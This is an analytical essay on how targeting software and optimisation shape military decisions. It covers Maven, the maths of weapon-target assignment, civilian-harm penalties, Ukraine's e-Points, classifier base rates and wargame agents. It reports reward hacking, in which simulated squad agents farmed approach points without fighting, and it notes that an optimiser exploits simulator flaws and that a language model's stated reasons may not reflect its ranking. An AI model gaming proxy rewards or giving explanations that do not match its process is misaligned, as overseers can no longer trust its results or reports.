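# Human control of military decisions shaped by algorithmic optimisation

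## How a targeting decision is made and where software enters it

Targeting means choosing what to attack and what to attack it with, then checking what the attack did. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades. More recently, several, including those of the United States, Israel and Ukraine, have adopted software that detects objects in drone video, proposes targets, ranks them or suggests which unit should strike. Formally, a human officer still approves or refuses each strike.

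This arrangement makes it hard to say who decides. Suppose an officer at a screen approves a strike on a truck. The strike would not happen without that approval, so the officer does decide something. But a program has already marked this truck, and not others, in many hours of video, ranked it fourth on a list of forty, and paired it with a drone eleven minutes away. The officer can reject all of this, but cannot easily review the video in which the program marked nothing or find out why the truck ranked fourth and not thirtieth.

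### The targeting cycle

US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides targeting into six phases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several countries' doctrines into four. Both versions cover much the same content, and in practice the phases overlap and staffs move back and forth between them. The six-phase version is more useful here because it separates the matching of weapons to targets from the commander's decision.

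The cycle starts with the commander, who states the aims of the operation, sets priorities among targets, and decides who may validate a target and who may approve the target list. The staff also write down how they will measure success. Software seems to play little part in this stage so far. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed public reporting up to September 2024 and found few details of AI use at the strategic level. Most of the reported uses were at lower levels, in finding and striking targets.

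Target development, the second phase, takes most of the labour. Intelligence analysts treat the adversary as a set of systems, such as an air-defence network or a fuel supply that runs from wells to refineries to storage tanks, and work out which parts matter. The doctrine has them estimate how important a part is to the enemy and to the commander's objective, how soon its loss would have an effect, and how much time and money a repair would take. A target must also be permissible under the law of war and the rules of engagement before anyone may attack it, and staff keep a separate no-strike list. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If that is right, commanders were receiving targeting decisions that had mostly taken shape already, long before anyone added AI.

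Software is now used heavily in this phase. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. His remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Some drone footage at that time went unwatched. Now computer-vision programs, which label objects in images, go through the video first and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. A person still examines what goes on the list, but the program largely determines where that person looks. This is better than leaving footage unreviewed, but there is a danger that analysts will start to treat a frame without boxes as one that somebody has checked.

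In the next step, capabilities analysis, staff work out which of the available weapons would have the effect the commander wants on each target. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for this work, a user selects a target and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and shows the time to strike, distance and fuel needed for each.

People usually mean the fourth phase when they speak of "the decision". The commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves a prioritised list, and the subordinate commands assign forces to it. A military lawyer advises. The software's role is mostly administrative. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes Maven as giving users a digital workflow in which the chain of command can approve a strike request.

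Units then plan their missions and attack. The doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, for targets known in advance, from dynamic targeting, for targets that appear or change status during current operations, usually the present 24 hours. The same general standards apply to both, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it. Staff also have to finish work that would otherwise take days before the chance to strike passes, so software that shortens each step is most appealing for dynamic targets, the ones staff may know least about.

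In the last phase, combat assessment, analysts judge what the attack achieved. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can now review damage reports from one round of attacks and use them to produce target lists for the next within minutes.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the whole process publicly in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how a few mouse clicks turn an object on the map into a detection, which then moves into a workflow. The system offers courses of action, and the user picks one and sends it for execution. This used to take eight or nine separate systems. Such demonstrations leave out most of the checking that doctrine requires. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that this one looked like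 an extended commercial for Palantir, the company that builds Maven, and said viewers wrongly came away thinking that AI was running the war.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Almost everything described so far is a decision-support system, meaning software that gives a person information, rankings or recommendations for a decision that the person formally makes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition on which a human expert can accept or reject the system's suggestions. Some of these systems only describe ("there is a vehicle here"), some predict ("the column will probably take this road"), and some recommend ("strike it with this"). A platform such as Maven does more than one of these.

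An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It compares its sensor data with a stored target profile. It need not use AI, and some classifications include landmines.

Blanchard and Bruun identify two differences between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase, while decision-support systems are used in several phases. Their mistakes also lead to harm differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier fires on it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system has no effect until a person acts on it. The safety case for decision support rests entirely on that extra step, which is only as good as the person's scrutiny. An officer who approves every recommendation unread adds little more than a short delay, which is one reason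 the line between the two kinds of system can blur in use.

Military writers often describe the human role as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person is in the loop when the system cannot continue until that person acts, as when a strike request waits for approval. A person is on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can stop it, as with the supervisor of an autonomous weapon that has an override. Decision support for targeting usually keeps a person in the loop. Nadibaidze and colleagues object that being in or on the loop doesn't guarantee any particular quality of involvement. They also find the picture of one human facing one machine too simple, since a strike may pass through several connected programs and many people. The analyst who confirms a yellow box and the commander who approves a strike are both in the loop, but they answer different questions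 using different information.

### Rules, learned models and scores

Older decision aids follow rules that a programmer wrote. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone with the formula can check it.

Nobody can write out a comparable rule for recognising a missile launcher in a blurred image, so engineers use a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples. They gather images, have people label what each one shows, and let a computer adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. This adjustment is called training. Thousands of people helped label and sort the data for Maven at the start. A trained model can be very accurate, but even its makers may struggle to explain from its internal numbers why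 it gave a particular answer.

The answer is usually a score, for example 0.83 for "launcher". Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a target. Systems can score people in the same way. Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency, reportedly took records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored individuals on how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. Such scores informed drone strikes, though probably as one part of a longer process. Lowering the threshold makes such a system flag more couriers, but also more people who merely move about like couriers.

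Software that ranks plans also needs an objective function, a formula that scores possible plans so that a computer can look for the best one. In an invented example, aircraft A can strike in 6 minutes and burns 900 kilograms of fuel, while aircraft B needs 9 minutes and burns 400. If the formula counts each minute as equal to 100 kilograms of fuel, A scores 1,500 and B scores 1,300, and B ranks first because lower scores are better. At 200 kilograms per minute, A scores 2,100 and B scores 2,200, so A ranks first. The person who set the value of a minute, perhaps years earlier, has affected which option appears at the top of the commander's screen.

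### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to deal with a backlog of drone video, which by 2019 came to more than 4 million hours. By the end of 2017 the project was supporting intelligence units in the campaign against the Islamic State. Google was an early partner, but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. "Maven" strictly refers to the whole programme, including the image-recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the platform people use to view the models' output and act on it.

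US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and industry sources say the number has grown since. The data sources include satellite and drone imagery, radar, electronic communications and intelligence reports. Officials say Maven takes in about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. From this data, Maven produces a shared live map marked with detections, lists of targets, ranked options for striking them and draft courses of action.

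Since late 2024 the platform has also used a large language model, which is trained on enormous quantities of text and can respond to requests in ordinary language. The model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, and it ran inside Palantir's software. Klare describes how a commander can ask for a list of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. A former Maven technology chief also credits language models with helping analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. This is a considerable change from marking objects in images, because an analyst can check a yellow box around a vehicle against the picture but can't check a judgement of strategic importance that way.

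Claude's place in the system became uncertain in 2026. Anthropic refused a contract change that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude and removed the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would be used in Maven. The Pentagon can therefore replace the model that ranks targets, and a different model might rank them differently.

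The best-known evidence of how Maven affects staffing comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched a development exercise in June 2023. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people, its targeting cell matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The headcounts show a hundredfold cut in people, although Kahn and colleagues restate it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target. The exercises ended in live fire at practice targets, so the comparison is evidence about efficiency but offers little evidence of how often either cell would have picked the wrong building. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour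 on which targets to choose and which to dismiss, which would allow 72 seconds per decision if 20 people shared them equally.

Maven has since spread well beyond one corps. By March 2026 every US regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and linked the growth to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An October agreement opened it to the entire Marine Corps. Not all users choose targets, since the platform now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In a memo of 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a program of record,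 with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September.

Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans* quotes Frank Whitworth, who called Maven a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker" when he was director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of the programme. A former defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) was less sure that this would last. The official thought Maven's new status could move it from a platform that generates targets for humans to review towards one from which the military does its targeting directly.

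Whitworth's description is correct about the formal approval. It leaves open how much of the decision a person makes when approving a target that software has found, ranked and matched to a weapon, and how much that person would have to decide for human control to be meaningful, that is, to exist in substance and not only in form.

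## How optimisation turns aims and trade-offs into numbers

Optimisation, the search for the best-scoring plan, was easy enough to do on paper when choosing between two aircraft. Staffs with dozens of weapons and targets face a much larger problem. Its standard mathematical form is the weapon-target assignment problem, which researchers have studied since the 1950s.

### The assignment problem

Give each target a number i and each weapon a number j. Vᵢ is the value of target i, meaning how much the attacker wants to destroy it. pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j destroys target i if someone fires it there. The plan itself consists of the xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon j goes to target i and 0 otherwise. The computer looks for the plan that makes this total as small as possible:

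Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The term 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that target i survives weapon j. An exponent of 1 leaves this chance unchanged, and an exponent of 0 turns it into 1, so a weapon aimed elsewhere has no effect on the product. Πⱼ multiplies these chances over all the weapons, which gives the chance that the target survives everything sent at it, provided that one weapon missing doesn't make another more likely to miss. Multiplying by Vᵢ gives the value the attacker should expect to remain at that target, and Σᵢ adds this up over all targets. A plan may use each weapon at most once, so for each weapon the xᵢⱼ add up to 0 or 1.

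Suppose a planner has two missiles and two targets, A with a value of 10 and B with a value of 6. Each missile has a 0.7 chance of destroying either target. Firing one missile at each target leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8. Firing both at A leaves 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 6 = 6.9, and firing both at B leaves 10.54. Firing one at each is best, since a second missile at A would help only if the first one missed.

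The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of weapons and targets. With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, each weapon has 21 options, including not being fired, which makes about 2.8 × 10²⁶ plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need roughly nine billion years to check them all. Cleverer methods rule out whole groups of plans at once, but the problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. Before Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues published *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (2003), no exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets, whereas theirs could handle 80 of each.

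Some large cases can now be solved. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, handle 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop, and solve exactly in seconds some problems that used to take hours. Other versions are still harder, such as those in which the attacker fires, looks at the result and fires again. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, still call exact methods impractical for large allocations with several objectives. They also study weapons spread over many vehicles, where no single computer has all the information.

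Engineers therefore use shortcuts that find a good plan without proving it is the best. A greedy method assigns one weapon at a time, each where it lowers the total most. Genetic algorithms combine parts of good plans into new ones. Simulated annealing makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan, because that can lead to a better one later. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) replaces the problem with a simpler, linear one that approximates it to a chosen accuracy. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) instead trains a model to make the assignments, and the model beat several of the usual algorithms.

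A shortcut can change who comes under attack. Suppose missile 1 has a 0.8 chance of destroying either target, while missile 2 has a 0.7 chance against A and cannot reach B. The greedy method sends missile 1 at A, where it removes the most value, so missile 2 can only be sent at A as well. The total expected value remaining is 6.6. Sending missile 2 at A and missile 1 at B would have left 4.2. The people at B escape attack because of the order in which the program made its calculations. With other numbers, the same shortcut would strike a target that the best plan leaves alone.

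### A price on civilian harm

Now suppose that families live next to B. An engineer can add a penalty, h, to the total of any plan that strikes B. Firing one missile at each target then scores 4.8 + h, while firing both at A still scores 6.9. The computer recommends one missile at each target if h is below 2.1, and both at A if h is above 2.1. Whoever set h made the moral judgement, and an officer who later approves the top-ranked plan may never learn of it.

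The figure of 2.1 is the difference in value between two uses of the same missile. Firing it at B removes 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 of value, while firing it as a second shot at A removes 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Striking B is therefore better by 4.2 − 2.1 = 2.1, and h must exceed that difference to protect anyone.

How much a given h protects the families therefore depends on every other number in the problem. With h at 3, the plan spares B. If an analyst then raises B's value from 6 to 8, the difference grows to 3.5 and the plan strikes B. With B's value back at 6, adding a third missile also makes the plan strike B, because a third shot at A would remove only 0.63 and the difference becomes 3.57. So the families are safer when the attacker has fewer missiles, even if h stays the same. All of this assumes that the hit probabilities and the estimate of who lives near B are right.

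Neither Ahuja and colleagues nor Mammadov and colleagues include a term like h in their formulas. Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage, but their formula adds only the value of surviving targets and the cost of the weapons. Any protection for civilians would have to come from the choice of targets entered into the formula or from a hard limit.

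A hard limit is a rule that no plan may break, however good its score. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) explains that, for practical limits such as range and launcher capacity, one common method can only approximate such rules by adding large penalties, while another enforces them exactly. For civilian harm, the choice between a penalty and a limit is a moral one. A high enough target value outweighs any penalty. A limit of five expected deaths rules out a sixth however valuable the target, but a plan expected to kill five people then scores the same as an otherwise identical plan expected to kill none. Neither a penalty nor a limit exactly matches the legal rule of proportionality, which weighs expected harm against expected military advantage.

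### Who sets the numbers, and when

*Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units* (Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2009) explains unusually clearly where weights come from. The researchers built a planning aid for the US Navy that assigns cruise missile tasks to ships and submarines, and worked out its objectives by interviewing the officers who coordinate such strikes. Those officers prefer to fire from ships that are about to leave the region, to leave busy ships undisturbed, and to avoid using a missile with more guidance equipment than the target needs. They also want each ship to keep enough missiles for later strikes.

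All of these preferences concern the fleet's own missiles and ships. Someone has already picked the targets and aimpoints by the time the program runs, so any weighing of harm to civilians has to happen earlier.

A missile saved today is worth something only if a better use for it turns up, so the formula has to include a number for that prospect. Planners who discount the future heavily, counting a result next week as worth much less than the same result now, will fire all their missiles immediately. Planners who discount it less will leave some of today's targets standing to save missiles for targets that may never appear.

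Different people set these numbers at different times. Analysts turn the commander's priorities into target values and revise those as intelligence comes in. Higher headquarters and lawyers set hard limits through no-strike lists and rules of engagement. Engineers decide what the formula contains and how it treats the future, perhaps years before anyone uses it in a war. The officer who approves a strike may have set none of these numbers. Newman and colleagues, however, let the strike coordinator override their program, even to name a specific missile. In their experience, planners distrust tools they cannot control and find ways to avoid using them.

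### When a measure becomes the aim

Many aims have no number to begin with. Nobody can directly measure how close an enemy is to giving up, so staffs use a proxy measure, which is something they can count and expect to rise and fall with the aim. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to set policy. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Anyone whose rewards depend on the number will look for ways to raise it, and some of those ways do nothing for the original aim. An optimising program also searches for whatever raises the score, and does so faster.

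The usual military example is the body count in Vietnam. With no front line to track, American commanders counted enemy dead, hoping to kill soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. High counts helped officers' careers, and units inflated their figures and reported dead civilians as fighters. For his book *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and a majority said the counts were often inflated. Even accurate counts would have been misleading, because North Vietnam could replace its losses and was willing to keep taking them.

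Newer measures track the pace of work. The US Army hopes to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. For an Air Force trial of software that matches weapons to targets, the first results Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* are that machines answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams. Speed is an advantage when a launcher is about to drive away. But a staff can also make more decisions per hour by thinking less about each one, and a team can reduce the minutes per strike by skipping a check instead of doing it faster.

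### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

A table of weights is central to Ukraine's drone war. The government sets a number of points for each kind of target, and drone crews, rather than a computer program, choose targets to maximise their points.

The scheme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, began as a pilot in August 2024. A unit earns points by uploading video of a strike to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield data system, for officials to check. It spends them on drones, ground robots or jamming equipment in an online shop run by Brave1, a government agency for defence technology. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year, on top of their normal supply. According to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові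 результати* (2026), the National Guard alone had earned more than 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, by November 2026. That is roughly $115 a point.

The point values have changed considerably. According to Shevko (2025), *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, a Russian infantryman was initially worth 3 points and a tank 40. Some drone teams chased armoured vehicles and ignored infantry who were getting dangerously close. The commander-in-chief and leading drone commanders argued about this at their monthly meetings, and the military raised the value of an infantryman to 6 points and later to as many as 12. At the rate above, 12 points would buy about $1,400 of equipment.

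In September 2025 the government doubled the points for personnel. The resulting figure is unclear, because *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (The Washington Post, May 2026) still gave 12. Brave1's director told the newspaper that Russia had pulled back its vehicles because drones were destroying them so quickly, and had turned to small groups of infantry. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an Australian Army journal article, describes the general limit this exposes, which is that optimisation treats an opponent's moves as accidents of nature. Russia was responding to the strikes that the old table rewarded, and people had to notice this and rewrite the table.

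Ukrainian officials have kept changing the e-Points system. The ministry's *Updated e-Points system* reports that in March 2026 it added snipers, army helicopters and mobile air-defence crews, along with a multiplier for inventive uses of unmanned systems. An enemy drone operator was worth only 3.2 points in mid-2025, according to one Ukrainian officer, but since April 2026 has been worth twice as much as an infantryman. The newest change, made on 4 December 2026, gives short-range air-defence units five times the usual points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone. Officials have also planned a coefficient for the distance of a strike, because one aim for 2026 was to cut Russian supply lines, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*.

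Soldiers' complaints fit Goodhart's law closely. A hit earns points only if the crew has at least two recordings of it, so crews put effort into filming as well as fighting. One regiment that flies 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines told Shevko that it often couldn't confirm its strikes. Some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones away from quiet sectors. Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a large military charity, objects in dev.ua's *We are creating a kind of "financial pyramid"* that no one earns points for keeping a city from being surrounded. He thinks priorities now come from the table of coefficients, when they should come from the commander and the situation.

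Yuriy Fedorenko, the commander of a drone regiment, replied that a minority of selfish commanders cause these problems. The points also had limited influence, since many units in 2025 got only about a fifth of their drones through them. The complaints are individual accounts and don't show how often points changed a crew's choice of target.

The official evidence of success is also hard to interpret because the ministry judges the scheme by the same number that the scheme rewards. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026), in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment*, credits the higher points for personnel with measurable improvements, and cites a record 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March 2026. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, reports that drone hits of all kinds rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264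 in October. The points may well have contributed, but units were also receiving hundreds of thousands of extra machines, Russia kept sending infantry forward, and units that earn drones for filmed hits have good reason to film more of them.

Video checks guard against the invented body counts of the Vietnam War, but they cannot show whether enemy losses are the right thing to count. In January 2026 the President of Ukraine, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, called 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because Russia could not replace that many. The American reasoning in Vietnam was similar, although Russia's difficulty in replacing its losses seems real. Analysts who spoke to The Washington Post thought the losses were hurting Russia's operations. But one of them, Franz-Stefan Gady, doubted that Russia would run out of men, and another, Michael Kofman, said killing infantry would not be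 enough to win.

### Whether explicit weights help

Defenders of optimisation can answer much of this by pointing out that commanders have always traded lives, missiles and time against each other, mostly by feel. A written weight lets other people see the trade-off and dispute it. Ukraine's experience supports them. Officers saw that 3 points for an infantryman was producing bad choices, argued about it and got it changed for hundreds of units at once. Correcting hundreds of commanders' private preferences for hitting tanks would have been much harder.

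The benefit depends on who can see the numbers. Ukraine classifies its point values, though the defence minister has posted some of them on social media. Officers at the monthly meetings could debate the whole table, but voters or a court would see only the values that officials chose to publish.

A reviewer can also read a weight without knowing its effect. Someone who saw h = 3 in the two-missile example might reasonably conclude that the families near B were safe, but would be wrong once a third missile became available. To discover this, the reviewer would have to run the program with different stocks and target values and see where the recommendation changes. Fast solvers make such tests quick for many problems, so a military that relies on written weights as a safeguard has little excuse for not running them.

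Omissions are harder to debate than numbers because a critic has to notice that something is missing before anyone can argue about its weight. The Ukrainian officer could complain about 3.2 points for a drone operator because the table had an entry for operators. It had no entry for holding a city, and the published assignment formulas have no term for the neighbours of a target.

With learned models, there may be no table to read. People can inspect the written score used to train a weapon-assignment model, but not the tendencies the model acquired in training. When a commander asks the language model in Maven to rank targets by strategic importance, it can do so without anyone having written down weights. It can give reasons for the ranking if asked, but those reasons may not describe how it produced the ranking.

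## What learned models estimate and how they err

The weapon-assignment formula takes target values and hit probabilities as given, but in practice they are estimates, and learned models can supply some of them. Such a model usually estimates something close to what a commander needs to know, but not quite the same. For instance, an image classifier estimates how much an object resembles the launchers in its training pictures, while the commander wants to know whether it is a launcher.

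### Classifiers and base rates

A classifier takes in an image, or a record such as a month of someone's phone use, and gives a score for each label. A score of 0.83 for "launcher" means that 83 out of 100 such objects are launchers only if someone has adjusted the scores to match how often the objects turned out to be launchers. Snow, new camouflage or an unfamiliar camera angle can lower accuracy, and an enemy can build decoys that score highly.

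Some systems label people. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, says it has 2 billion pictures of faces from Russian social media, and has offered its system to Ukraine. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) call the system's overall reliability unclear. Israel's Lavender system reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

Even an accurate classifier can produce a list on which most people are wrongly flagged. In a hypothetical area of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 are fighters. The classifier flags 90 percent of the fighters, or 18,000 people, and 2 percent of the other 980,000, or 19,600 people. Only 48 percent of the 37,600 people on the list are fighters. An official could still truthfully call the system 98 percent accurate, because it labels 978,400 of the million people correctly.

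This happens because fighters are rare, making up only 2 percent of the population here, a share called the base rate. The same classifier would produce a list that was 98 percent correct where half the population are fighters, and 4 percent correct where only one person in a thousand is. A successful trial in one province is therefore weak evidence that a list from another will be accurate. To judge a list's accuracy, the commander would also need to know the base rate, and in an insurgency nobody has a reliable count of fighters.

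Raising the threshold makes the list more accurate but misses more fighters. If the stricter setting flags 60 percent of fighters and 0.2 percent of others, the list shrinks to 12,000 fighters and 1,960 other people. About 86 percent of the names are then right, but the classifier misses 8,000 fighters instead of 2,000. Adding a second test can work better still if its errors are independent of the first test's. Another classifier with the original error rates, run only on the 37,600 names, would keep 16,200 fighters and 392 others. If both classifiers rely on the same phone records, though, both will probably fail to distinguish the courier from the travelling salesman, and the second test will remove far fewer non-fighters.

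### When the category itself is vague

The example assumed that everyone agrees who is a fighter. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, criticised that kind of assumption in *Algorithmic warfare and the reinvention of accuracy* (2020), an article about Project Maven. She argues that people who talk of precision confuse how reliably a weapon hits what it is aimed at with whether that was a legitimate target. Better sensors and models can improve the aim, but they can't settle who is a legitimate target when the military defines its targets loosely. Suchman expects automation to worsen the problem, making operations "at once discriminatory and indiscriminate in their targeting".

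Suppose 8,000 of the 19,600 people wrongly flagged in the invented list cook or drive for the fighters. A headquarters that counts them as fighters can report that 69 percent of its list is correct, up from 48 percent, without changing the classifier. Nobody could detect this from accuracy figures, because they measure agreement with labels that people chose. A stricter definition doesn't necessarily help. An army could define a militant as anyone who phones three known militants in a week, and a classifier might then identify such people almost perfectly, even though making those calls doesn't justify killing them.

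Many military categories aren't vague, which is the best reply to Suchman's article. Whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher or a grain lorry is a matter of fact, and a model that confuses the two less often will get fewer lorry drivers killed. Where categories are vague, human analysts have to work with them too, so removing the software wouldn't remove the problem. Wood and colleagues' main point is that "military AI" covers very different systems, and a criticism of one type need not hold for another. They don't address Suchman's article directly, but the point applies to it.

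This reply works for equipment, although correctly labelling a launcher doesn't establish whether its crew is surrendering or who lives next door. The reply is much weaker for systems that score people as suspected militants. Suchman argues that more accuracy can't repair a category that was wrong, and for these systems that seems right to me as a matter of logic.

### Agents trained in simulated battles

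In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes a state s, such as the positions of all units, and takes an action a, such as moving or firing. It receives a reward and finds itself in a new state s′. Over many simulated battles, training favours the actions that lead to the most reward in total. One common method estimates a value, Q, for each action in each state:

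Q(s,a) = expected reward + γ · max Q(s′,a′)

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action, a′, available in the next state. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If an action brings 2 points now and leads to a state where the best action is worth 10, then with γ at 0.9 its value is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 percent.

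In a very small game, a program can keep every Q in a table and correct the entries until the two sides of the equation agree. A battle has far too many states for such a table. Twenty units on a map of 100 squares have 10⁴⁰ possible arrangements if units may share squares, and positions on real ground vary continuously. Even with enough memory, learning each entry separately would take too long, according to Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory. Engineers therefore train a neural network to approximate Q. For a state that never came up in training, the network gives an estimate based on the states that did, which can be badly wrong if the new state differs in an important way. Errors also spread, because the equation calculates each value from other estimates.

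*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a recent attempt at the US Army Cyber Institute to use such agents for planning. The prototype is meant to suggest plans to leaders of small units within six hours, running on a $4,000 to $5,000 computer. In the test, a simulated squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village. Destroying the squad earned 5 points and each enemy death earned 0.45. Losing soldiers subtracted similar amounts. To guide the agent, Corbett also gave it 0.002 points for each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy.

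The agents learned to score well without fighting. The standard version averaged 7.75 points with no kills, and the highest-scoring of the five versions averaged 8.66, also with no kills. Corbett removed the rewards for individual kills and losses from one version, which averaged 2.04 points and was the only one that killed anyone.

Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on a mediocre path. The rewards may be another reason. An agent that kills nobody can earn points only by approaching the enemy, but it can earn up to 10 this way over a run of 5,000 decisions. Killing all ten enemy soldiers earns 9.5 and ends the run. The approach points were a proxy for progress towards a fight, and the agents collected them without fighting. Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably insufficient and proposes starting training from the human leader's own plan, which nobody has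 yet tested in this system. The agents were trained for a few hours on a desktop computer, so their results are weak evidence of what a large laboratory could train in weeks.

Larger efforts have also struggled with wargames. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) wrote that no agent generally outperformed humans at wargames, although agents had beaten the best players at some other games. In late 2025 they still ranked learned agents below both humans and hand-written scripts, and found that performance often fell as scenarios grew. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025), they combined the two methods. A learned manager picks an area of the map for each group of three units, and scripted rules handle the moving and shooting. They report that this combination performed significantly better.

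A tournament announced in October may provide a more direct comparison with people. US Marines and other troops were due to play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*).

### When the war differs from the simulator

A win in a simulator matters to a commander only if the simulator resembles the war. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists four ways the two can differ, and each has a military version. Observations differ when the simulator supplies exact enemy positions but the real unit gets a two-hour-old report. Actions differ when an order to cross a bridge always works in the simulator but the real bridge has collapsed. The consequences of an action differ when simulated defenders retreat under fire but real ones counterattack.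 The reward may also be wrong, as when the agent earns points for enemy deaths in a campaign that depends on winning the support of a town's residents.

Corbett's simulator had several of these gaps. Its soldiers couldn't take cover in buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead, and the agents received the coordinates of their objective.

An agent trained in simulation can lose almost all of its performance when it runs on a physical system. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a study with no military content, one such agent scored below 0.03 on a scale that compares agents with human performance. Military agents might transfer better or worse, but there is some reason to fear worse, because an enemy may be trying to do something unexpected.

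More optimisation can widen the gap between simulated and real results. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, explain that a strong optimiser will exploit even small inaccuracies in a simulator. If the simulator slightly underestimates a machine gun's range across open ground, an agent that searches millions of routes will tend to find one that looks safe but crosses that ground within the gun's real range. A weaker search might never have found that route.

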